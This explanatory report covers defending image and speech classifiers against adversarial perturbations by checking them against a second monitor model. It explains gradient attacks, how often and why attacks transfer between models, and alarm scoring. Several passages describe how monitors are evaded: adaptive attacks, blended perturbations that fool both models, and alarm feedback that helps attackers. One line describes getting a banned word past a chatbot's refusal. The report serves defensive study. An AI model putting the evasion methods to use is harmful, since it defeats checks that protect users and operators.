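# Detecting adversarial inputs by disagreement with a second model

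## What is an adversarial input, and what can a second model do about it?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint for people to see to a photograph, which changed the label it got from GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time. In the version printed in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the picture looks like a panda to any human both before and after the change, but the network labels the altered copy "gibbon".

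Speech recognisers can be fooled in the same way. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong sentences for each, and altered the recording to make Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe each sentence exactly. They succeeded every time. The noise they added was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

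Newer models have the same weakness. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made barely visible changes to violent, sexual and otherwise unsafe images and had commercial AI models screen both versions. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the originals and 9.1% of the altered copies. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7% and 1.0%.

One family of defences leaves the vulnerable model unchanged and runs a second model on the same input as a check. An attacker usually designs the alteration, or perturbation, to fool one particular network. A different network may still identify the panda correctly, and the mismatch between the two answers is then a warning that something is wrong with the picture. The model whose answers people use is called the protected model, and the one that checks it is called the monitor.

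### How an attacker finds the perturbation

GoogLeNet is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It computes a score for every class, usually scaled so that the scores add up to one, and picks the class with the highest score. Many people treat that top score as the model's confidence. During training, developers adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the correct class gets a low score. They use the gradient to decide which way to adjust. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how much the loss rises or falls when that weight increases slightly.

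An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture. Hold the weights fixed, take the slopes with respect to the pixels, and the list now shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would make the classifier more wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-line recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss, and ∇ₓ J the list of pixel slopes. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The result is x′, the adversarial input.

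The amount ε is also the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In the most common convention, it caps the change to any single pixel value. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) follows this convention too. In the GoogLeNet demonstration, ε was 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple model to explain how such a small change can have a large effect. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value shifts by ε in the direction that increases the total, the total rises by ε times the average magnitude of the weights times the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. With ε at 0.007 and an average magnitude of 0.01, the total rises by about 10.5, although no single value has changed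 noticeably. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

Their results fit that view. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 (on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1) raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%. A stronger neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of these errors, which is why a second model could be useful.

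*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast rather than optimal. Its single step relies on slopes that hold only near the original picture. The repeated form finds better attacks for the same budget. It takes a small step, recomputes the slopes at the new picture, steps again, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions that are often used in experiments. The basic iterative method starts from the clean image, while projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times.

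Attacks succeed much more often with a larger budget. Nie and colleagues attacked six commercial models and counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the altered image matched a different picture the attacker had chosen. Their average success rate was 47.7% with a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness steps), 67.3% with 12/255 and 81.4% with 16/255. A claim that a monitor catches 95% of attacks therefore means little without the budget.

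An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the slopes exactly, and an attack with access to them is called a white-box attack. A black-box attack works without the weights, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes two common methods. The attacker can send the model many slightly different inputs and estimate the slopes from its answers, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. The attacker can also build the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the target too.

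Some adversarial inputs are made without gradients. Text has no pixel brightness to adjust, so attackers add, swap or disguise words instead. NIST mentions an attack that draws a forbidden word in keyboard characters to get it past a chatbot that refuses the plain word. Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. In a case study that NIST recounts, researchers examined 4,600 web page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial inputs, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

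### What happens to an input in a monitored system

Suppose the panda picture arrives at a system with a monitor. The system passes it to both the monitor and the protected model, which labels it "gibbon". If the monitor is another image classifier, it produces its own label, perhaps "panda", and a comparison step computes an alarm score that is higher the more the two outputs differ. If the monitor was instead trained to spot altered pictures, it outputs an alarm score directly. The system then compares the score with a threshold chosen by its operator. If the score is below the threshold, the system returns the protected model's label unchanged. Otherwise, it flags the input.

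The response to a flagged input depends on the setting. A content filter can block it. A slower process can queue it for human review. The phishing detector did this with its uncertain cases, and analysts found that only about one in 46 was adversarial. A system that must respond at once can hand the input to a slower, more careful model or to a fallback rule such as braking.

When two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which one. It also does not prove an attack, since two classifiers sometimes disagree on ordinary pictures. The rate at which they do so is their natural disagreement, and it sets a minimum false alarm rate unless the comparison is more sophisticated than checking whether the labels match. The comparison can also miss an attack if the perturbation makes both models predict "gibbon".

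### Why not fix the protected model instead?

An alternative is to make the protected model harder to fool, mainly through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs throughout training and feed them to the model with the correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly.

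Adversarial training has a worse trade-off on harder images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained models classified between 27% and 64% of images correctly under a standard battery of attacks. They classified 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, which was substantially worse than ordinary models of the same architecture. Adversarial training therefore reduces accuracy on clean images, which are the great majority of inputs, and the model still gets many of the attacked ones wrong.

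Detecting an adversarial input is probably no easier than classifying it correctly, even though a monitor only has to raise an alarm, while a robust model has to recover the right answer from the altered picture. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as difficult as building a model that resists them. Monitors that do well against ordinary attacks may also do much worse against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the monitor.

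The practical case for a monitor is stronger than the theoretical one. Nobody has to retrain the protected model, which may belong to another company, and its answers on unflagged inputs don't change. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that a detector could be useful even alongside a robust classifier, because when the robust classifier and the original one give different answers, somebody still has to find out whether an attack is the reason.

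### Two kinds of monitor

A disagreement monitor does the same task as the protected model, or a related one, and the difference between their outputs triggers the alarm. A trained detector instead learns to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones from examples of both. One design in Aldahdooh and colleagues' survey is a separate network that classifies the raw image as clean or adversarial without using the protected model's output.

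A trained detector depends on the attacks its developers included, so it may miss a new kind of perturbation. A disagreement monitor does not require a list of known attacks, but it works only if the perturbation fails on the second model, or at least affects it differently from the first.

The two categories overlap. Several disagreement monitors feed the two models' outputs into a small additional classifier that developers train on examples of attacks. The survey describes one of these, a "bi-model mismatch" detector for images. This report still counts them as disagreement monitors because the second model itself has only learned the ordinary task.

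### Programs that check one another

The idea of catching errors by comparing independent answers is much older than adversarial inputs. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, also called multiversion programming. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other, ideally using different algorithms and programming languages. The versions run in parallel, and a supervising program compares their results at agreed checkpoints. If one version's result differs from the rest, the supervising program can use the majority's result. The method assumed that teams working separately would seldom make the same mistake in the same place. Engineers have used it in railway switching and airliner flight-control software, and later to detect attacks on previously unreported software flaws.

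Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) apply the idea to speech recognition in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*. They treat different speech recognisers as programs written independently to the same specification, turning sound into text, and an adversarial recording as an exploit that works on one program and fails on the others. Their system sends each recording to the protected recogniser and one or more others, scores how similar the transcriptions are, and passes those scores to a small classifier that decides whether the recording is adversarial.

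The analogy is imperfect. With three or more versions of a program, a majority vote can overrule the faulty one, but comparing a single monitor with the protected model can only show that they differ. Correct programs should also agree on every valid input, which no two neural networks do. Programming errors are accidental, whereas an attacker may look for a mistake that both models share. Even for ordinary software, later experiments cast doubt on how independently the versions fail.

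### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe how well a monitor works at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Take an invented day's traffic of 10,100 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

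The detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Even at these rates, only 90 of the 290 flagged inputs are adversarial, so a human reviewer would spend more than two-thirds of the time on normal inputs. For the first row, Aldahdooh and colleagues count only attacks that fooled the protected model. Someone who also counts failed attempts will get a different detection rate from the same monitor.

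Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial inputs but also causes more false alarms. Suppose three adversarial inputs get alarm scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three adversarial inputs with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.25 catches all three, but also flags one of the three clean inputs.

Researchers often compare monitors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A monitor that guesses at random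 gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones with more false alarms than any operator would accept, so a monitor with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

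## Why does a perturbation made for one model often fail on another?

A perturbation that fools the protected model often leaves the monitor's answer unchanged, but far from always. Whether the answer changes depends on the two models, the attack, and which model the attacker used to make the perturbation.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each multiply four input values by four weights and add the products. A positive total means "panda" and a negative total means "gibbon". Model A, the protected model, has weights (2, 1, −1, 1). Model B, the monitor, has weights (1, −2, −1, 1). For the input (0, 0, 0, 1), both totals are +1, so both models classify it as "panda".

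An attacker who knows A's weights applies the sign method with a budget of 0.3. Every value moves by 0.3 in whichever direction lowers A's score:

| Input value | Change | Effect on A's score | Effect on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | | −1.5 | −0.3 |

A's score drops to −0.5, and its answer changes to "gibbon". B's score drops only to 0.7, so B still answers "panda" and the mismatch raises an alarm.

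B is no more robust than A, since a sign attack made on B with the same budget would also lower B's score by 1.5. The attack made on A fails on B because of the second input value, which counts towards "panda" in A and against it in B. Lowering that value reduces A's score but adds 0.6 to B's, which cancels two-thirds of the drop caused by the other three values.

The reverse attack, made on B and applied to A, does better. Its perturbation is (−0.3, +0.3, +0.3, −0.3), which lowers A's score by 0.9, to 0.1. A budget of 0.34 would flip A, while an attack made on A needs a budget above 1 to flip B. Transfer can therefore be much easier in one direction than the other, even between two models of the same size and type.

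### The general rule

When a perturbation is small, the change in a model's loss is roughly the change in each pixel times that model's slope for the pixel, added up over all pixels. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this to work out how much of an attack survives the move to another model. The formula is simplest if the budget ε caps the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each pixel:

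increase in B's loss ≈ ε · ‖∇ₓJ_B‖ · cos θ

Here ‖∇ₓJ_B‖ is the length of B's gradient and θ is the angle between A's gradient and B's. An attack made directly on B would raise its loss by ε · ‖∇ₓJ_B‖, and cos θ is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and 2/7, or about 0.29, in the worked example.

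The same logic applies to a sign attack, but the formula is slightly different because the attack uses only the signs of A's slopes. In the example, a sign attack keeps 0.2 of its damage when moved from A to B (0.3 out of 1.5) and 0.6 when moved from B to A (0.9 out of 1.5). These shares can differ even though the angle is the same in both directions.

If two models had unrelated gradients over a colour image with 150,528 values, those gradients would be almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine typically well under 0.01. An attack transferred from one model to the other would then do about as little as random noise, so it is surprising that attacks on real networks transfer as often as they do.

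Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on several types of model trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The better two models' gradients aligned, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. Anyone with both models can compute the alignment without running an attack, so it is a quick first check on a candidate monitor. Further checks are needed because the formula describes the loss close to the original picture, and a strong attack may move well beyond that.

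### How often attacks transfer between image classifiers

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) was the first large study of transfer between the two main kinds of image classifier. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond to local detail such as edges and textures. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer.

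The study used eight models on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Four were vision transformers (ViT), one of them a hybrid with a convolutional part. Two were Big Transfer models (BiT), which are large convolutional networks, and two were ordinary convolutional networks of the ResNet type. Only the ViT and BiT models had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger collection.

For each pair, Mahmood and colleagues picked m = 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. They attacked model i and counted how often model j got the altered image wrong:

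t(i → j) = (number of altered images that model j misclassifies) / m

They ran the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the momentum iterative method, a repeated attack that carries over part of its direction from earlier steps. The budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, and they kept the highest of the three rates. These are the results for five of the eight models, in per cent:

| Attacked model | Tested on ViT-B-16 | Tested on ViT-L-16 | Tested on BiT-50x1 | Tested on BiT-101x3 | Tested on ResNet-56 |
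|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 13.9 |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 13.0 |
| BiT-50x1 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| BiT-101x3 | 20.3 | 13.7 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 85.9 |

The table's rows are the attacked models, according to its caption and the examples in the discussion, though one passage in the paper swaps rows and columns.

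For the table entries that pair a model with itself, Mahmood and colleagues made the attacks on a second copy that they had trained independently. Those attacks succeeded at least 85.9% of the time, so a retrained copy of the protected model would make a very poor monitor. A larger model of the same kind is not much better, since attacks made on ViT-B-16 fooled ViT-L-16, which has twice as many layers, on 88.9% of images. Attacks succeed much less often between the three groups.

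Shared training data may matter as much as shared architecture in whether an attack transfers. Attacks on ViT-L-16, a transformer, fooled BiT-50x1 on 42.5% of images, while attacks on ResNet-56, which is convolutional like BiT-50x1, fooled it on only 22.5%. ViT-L-16 and BiT-50x1 had both been trained on ImageNet-21K, and ResNet-56 had not. On the ImageNet benchmark, where the ResNets had also been trained on ImageNet photographs, the order reverses. Attacks on a ResNet-50 fooled BiT-50x1 on 55.3% of images, and attacks on ViT-L-16 fooled it on 40.0%. ResNet-56 is also a smaller and less accurate network, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

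### Which model should watch which?

Suppose BiT-50x1 is the protected model and ViT-L-16 is the monitor. Attacks on the protected model cause the monitor to mislabel 5.7% of images. If the two models swap roles, the monitor mislabels 42.5%. Both arrangements run the same networks and need the same amount of computation, but more than seven times as many attacks could get through in the second.

Someone choosing a monitor should therefore use the protected model's row, which covers attacks made on that model. The average of the two directions, about 24% for this pair, is not accurate for either choice of protected model.

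A low transfer rate isn't enough to make a second model a good detector, because the two models also need to agree on clean images. Among the models in the row, attacks on ViT-L-16 transfer least often to ResNet-56, at 13.0%. But ResNet-56 labels only 92.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 99.1% for ViT-L-16, so the two must disagree on at least 6.3% of clean images, which would cause false alarms. BiT-101x3 labels 98.7% of clean images correctly and would cause far fewer false alarms, but attacks on ViT-L-16 fool it more than three times as often as they fool ResNet-56.

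The asymmetry also occurs between convolutional networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet models in all 306 ordered pairs, found that attacks on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but attacks on Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG-16. Attacks on VGG networks transferred unusually well to other models generally, which makes a VGG difficult to protect by checking for disagreement with a second model.

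BiT and ViT may differ because BiT's slopes change more from point to point. A single step of the fast gradient sign method left BiT-101x3 correct on 85.2% of images and ViT-L-16 on 56.3%, although PGD, which recomputes the slopes at each step, defeated both almost every time. An attack that needs repeated corrections may fit details of BiT that no other network shares. Mahmood and colleagues did not test this explanation.

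### When both models are wrong

The monitor can still detect an attack that fools both models if they give different wrong labels, such as "dog" and "frog" for an altered image of a cat. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They took images that both models had classified correctly, kept the attacks that fooled the first model, and counted how often the second gave the correct label, the same wrong label or a different wrong label.

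On three ten-class image collections, most of the attacks that fooled the second model made it give the same wrong label as the first. The share of these identical mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate. A monitor that only compares labels can't detect these mistakes, and they are most common in the pairs of models with the most transfer.

Different mistakes never disappeared, however. On the STL-10 photographs, they made up around 20% of the outcomes for one single-step attack, even when the two networks had the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations led to more identical mistakes but not to fewer different ones. A transfer rate such as the 42.5% above is therefore an upper limit on the share of adversarial inputs that a label comparison would miss, though the true share is probably not much lower.

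### Why do attacks transfer at all?

The best-known explanation is that networks learn the same fragile patterns from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish two properties:

- A feature is useful if it goes with the correct label on average: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
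- A useful feature is robust if this survives the worst perturbation δ within the budget: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

An animal's ears might be a robust feature of a photograph. A faint texture that is more common in cat pictures could be useful but fragile, since a small perturbation can erase it or replace it with the texture of another class. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps it classify images, so the network learns both kinds.

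Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They assigned each picture a wrong class by a fixed rule, perturbed the picture until an ordinary network predicted that class, and then changed its label to match. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The visible content had suggested the wrong class throughout training, so the network must have learned something real about the classes from the perturbations. When the wrong classes were chosen at random instead, accuracy was 63.3%, though a little of that may have come from visible features.

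To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with a ResNet-50. Ordinary attacks on a ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from its perturbations. Five architectures is a small sample, but a separate result supports the same connection. Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations designed not to transfer, and a network could not learn to classify normal images from them.

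Nakkiran's perturbations also show that fragile features don't explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. Bugs are easier for a disagreement monitor to detect than attacks on shared features, because a second network is unlikely to have the same blind spot.

Researchers disagree about how widely networks share these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained in four ways: from labels, by matching related views of a picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. It found that fragile features useful for one kind of training were not useful for the others, and that attacks made for one training objective hardly transferred to networks trained with another. If that holds more generally, changing how the monitor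 is trained could help as much as changing its architecture.

Demontis and colleagues emphasize the shape of a model's loss more than what the model learns. A model trained with little regularization has a loss with many small peaks and dips, and an attack on it can end up on a peak that exists only in that model. In their experiments, attacks made on smoother models transferred better, and smoother models were also harder to fool because their gradients were smaller. This suggests that the monitor should be smooth, although the comparison holds only between models of the same type, and most of the models they tested were small.

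The same idea explains why the most effective attack on one model can transfer poorly to another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared attack methods on versions of the image classifier Inception. One iterative attack fooled the network it was made for more than 99% of the time, while the fast gradient sign method did so least often. The results suggested that the methods most effective on their own network transferred least.

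Shared training data is a third possible explanation, but attacks can transfer even when the two models learn from different examples. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, shows two simple classifiers trained to separate handwritten 3s from 7s on different subsets of the same collection. Their weights were similar, so the same perturbations should work on both. Demontis and colleagues trained the attacker's model and the target on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and attacks still transferred, about as well even when the attacker had only a fifth of that data. Keeping the training set secret is therefore little protection if an attacker can collect similar data.

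These explanations fit together fairly well. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, which gives them gradients that point in similar directions. A smooth loss makes it easier for an attacker to find a direction that both networks share.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far a perturbation must go to change each model's answer. For two neural networks trained on handwritten digits, a perturbation with an average length of 1.64 changed the first network's answer. In the same direction, the second network's answer changed at a point only 0.32 away from there on average. An attack that goes slightly further than it needs to will therefore often fool both networks, and the attacks in the paper allowed perturbations of length up to 5.

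Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails completely. They started with a linear model and a slightly more complex "quadratic" model, both trained to tell 3s from 7s. Attacks originally transferred between the two at a rate above 60%. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image so that the product of the pixels' values revealed the digit, a clue that only the quadratic model could use. Small perturbations could still fool each model, but they no longer transferred to the other.

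The dataset is artificial, but the two models are accurate and rely on different features, which is what a disagreement monitor needs. An attacker could still fool both by adding the two perturbations together. The same is true of models A and B in the worked example, where the perturbation (−0.3, +0.1, +0.3, −0.3) stays within the budget and takes both scores to −0.1. Mahmood and colleagues built a blended-gradient attack on the same principle for an attacker who has the weights of both networks.

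### Attacks built to transfer

Transfer rates between transformers and convolutional networks may be low because the networks rely on different features, or because the attacks miss features the networks share. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) argue for the second explanation in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*.

A vision transformer keeps a summary of the picture, called the class token, which it updates in each of a series of blocks, and it computes its answer from the final version. A standard attack targets only that final answer. Naseer and colleagues attached a classifier to the class token after every block and made perturbations that attacked all of these classifiers together. Because early versions of the token carry little information about the class, the team also trained a small added module to make them more useful.

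They attacked DeiT-B, a transformer with 86 million parameters, and tested the perturbed images on ResNet-152 with a budget of 16/255. The momentum iterative method alone fooled the ResNet 44.7% of the time, close to the 40.8% that Mahmood and colleagues had found for ViT-L-16 and a ResNet-152 at about the same budget. Adding the new technique raised the rate to 70.2%. When the attack also resized and padded the image at random between steps, which keeps it from depending on exact pixel positions, the new technique raised the rate from 59.1% to 84.9%. A ResNet monitor would then classify only about 15% of the attacked images correctly, down from more than half with the momentum method alone.

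Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, got a similar increase without training anything extra. When computing the slopes, they discarded the most extreme values inside each block, which they believed reflect quirks of the attacked network. Attacks made for the transformer PiT-B then fooled the convolutional network Inception-v3 72.1% of the time, up from 36.3% with the momentum method.

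However, the gap between architectures remained. With a further refinement, attacks on PiT-B fooled transformers 82.3% of the time on average and ordinary convolutional networks 68.9%. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 76.0% and 46.7%. Naseer and colleagues are right that weak attacks explained much of the low transfer, but they overstate their case by claiming these were the only cause.

Attacks that transfer from convolutional networks to transformers have improved less. *NAT* (2025) trained attacks against individual neurons of VGG-16 and tested them on 41 ImageNet models. The attacks fooled seven transformers 25.0% of the time on average with a single query, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier method. The rate rose to 44.9% with 10 queries and 53.5% with 40. Extra queries help only an attacker who can tell which attempts worked, so a system that reveals whether its monitor raised an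 alarm helps the attacker.

An average over transformers also hides large differences between them. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, attacks made on the convolutional network VGG-19 fooled the large transformer ViT-L 16.9% of the time and a small one, T2T-7, 58.6% of the time. A transformer is a reasonable first choice for checking a convolutional network, but which transformer is used matters a great deal.

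Other recent results are less encouraging. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that adversarial patches (visible patterns that an attacker can place in a scene) designed for convolutional object detectors also fooled transformer classifiers. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% for convolutional networks. Transfer rates measured on everyday photographs may therefore poorly predict rates in other fields.

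*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transferred better than attacks made on ordinary ones. This held within each architecture and in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already used slightly robust networks to make highly transferable attacks that cause a model to predict a wrong class chosen by the attacker. A likely reason is that adversarial training removes a network's most fragile features, so an attack has to change features that other networks use too.

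If an operator hardens the protected model and then adds a monitor, fewer attacks may succeed, but the monitor may miss a larger share of those that do. An attacker can also train their own hardened network and use it to create attacks on a system whose weights are secret. Any measured transfer rate is best treated as a minimum, because a later attacker can use a better method than the one tested.

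## How is disagreement between two classifiers turned into an alarm?

The protected model and the monitor each produce a list of scores for a picture, one per class. An alarm rule turns the two lists into a decision to flag the picture or let it through. The simplest rule compares only the top label in each list. Other rules also compare the scores, or pass both lists to a small extra classifier.

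### Comparing labels

Write f(x) for the protected model's scores on picture x and g(x) for the monitor's. The label rule raises an alarm when the highest-scoring classes differ:

argmax f(x) ≠ argmax g(x)

This rule has no settings, and it works even if the protected model returns only a label. But without a threshold, the operator can't control the false-alarm rate, as Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*. That rate is how often the two models disagree on inputs that aren't adversarial.

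The accuracy of the two models limits how often they can disagree on unaltered images. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, paired two convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. VGG16 mislabelled 7.50% of the test images and ResNet50 mislabelled 7.96%.

- Natural disagreement is lowest if ResNet50 repeats every one of VGG16's mistakes, wrong label included, and adds a few of its own. The two then differ on 7.96 − 7.50 = 0.46% of images.
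- It is highest if they never get the same image wrong. They then differ on 7.50 + 7.96 = 15.46%.
- If their mistakes are independent, exactly one network is wrong on 0.0750 × 0.9204 + 0.9250 × 0.0796 = 14.27% of images. Both are wrong on another 0.60%. With wrong labels spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they choose different ones eight times out of nine, which adds 0.53%. The total is about 14.8%.

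On 10,000 clean images, independent mistakes would therefore cause about 1,480 false alarms, close to the maximum of 1,546.

Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the true figure is probably much lower. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, rather than the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

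Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and data but different starting weights or a different order of training images. The disagreement rate within a pair could have been anything from zero to twice the error rate, but it was close to the error rate. If the same holds for VGG16 and ResNet50, they would disagree on about 8% of clean images. Networks with different architectures may share fewer mistakes than networks with the same architecture, so 8% could be too low.

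A monitor whose errors differ from the protected model's is less likely to be fooled by an attack on that model, but it causes more false alarms. Defences that train networks to disagree with each other have the same trade-off.

Higher accuracy makes the trade-off much less severe. ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3 are 99.1% and 98.7% accurate, so they would disagree on only 2.2% of clean images even if they never made a mistake on the same image.

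Some false alarms are useful because they flag clean inputs that VGG16 misclassified. If VGG16 and ResNet50 made independent mistakes, VGG16 would be wrong in about half of the clean cases where they disagreed.

### Comparing scores

Comparing labels treats a slight disagreement between the models the same as a complete one. It also misses attacks that lower the monitor's confidence in the right answer and make both models give the same wrong label. Two common scores use more of the available information.

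The L1 distance adds up the differences between the two lists, class by class:

d(x) = Σᵢ |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)|

It is 0 when the lists are identical and 2 when each model puts all its confidence in a different class.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, use a score that needs only a label from the protected model. They take that label, y, and look up how much confidence the monitor gives it:

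I(x) = 1 − g_y(x)

This score is at least 0.5 when the labels differ, because the monitor gives another class at least as much confidence as y.

Here are three invented pictures of a panda, with scores listed in the order panda, gibbon, dog:

| Picture | Protected model | Monitor | Labels differ? | L1 distance | Monitor's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, monitor still correct | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | Yes | 1.10 | 0.60 |
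| Clean but blurry | 0.52, 0.46, 0.02 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.02 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Attacked, monitor also fooled | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.51, 0.04 | No | 0.92 | 0.49 |

The label rule flags the blurry picture and misses the attack that fooled both models. An L1 threshold of 0.5 gets all three inputs right. No threshold on the monitor's uncertainty gets all three right, because the monitor is more uncertain about the blurry picture than about one of the attacks.

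The monitor's doubt does better than the L1 distance on attacks that stop as soon as the protected model's label changes. Suppose the protected model gives "gibbon" 0.51 and "panda" 0.49, while the monitor gives them 0.10 and 0.90. The L1 distance is only 0.82 out of a possible 2, but the monitor's doubt is 0.90 out of a possible 1.

Han and colleagues compared four scores and found that the monitor's uncertainty was the most effective. They tested it on seven attacks, some made with the protected model's weights and some without. Its average AUC was 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on ImageNet. When the protected model was adversarially trained, the averages were 99.3% and 96.8%.

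The choice of monitor mattered. Han and colleagues took pictures that VGG19 labeled "airplane" because of an attack and checked how much confidence other models gave that label. An ordinary ResNet34 gave it high confidence, so it would have been a poor monitor. Three other models gave it low confidence: an adversarially trained ResNet34, a vision transformer, and CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

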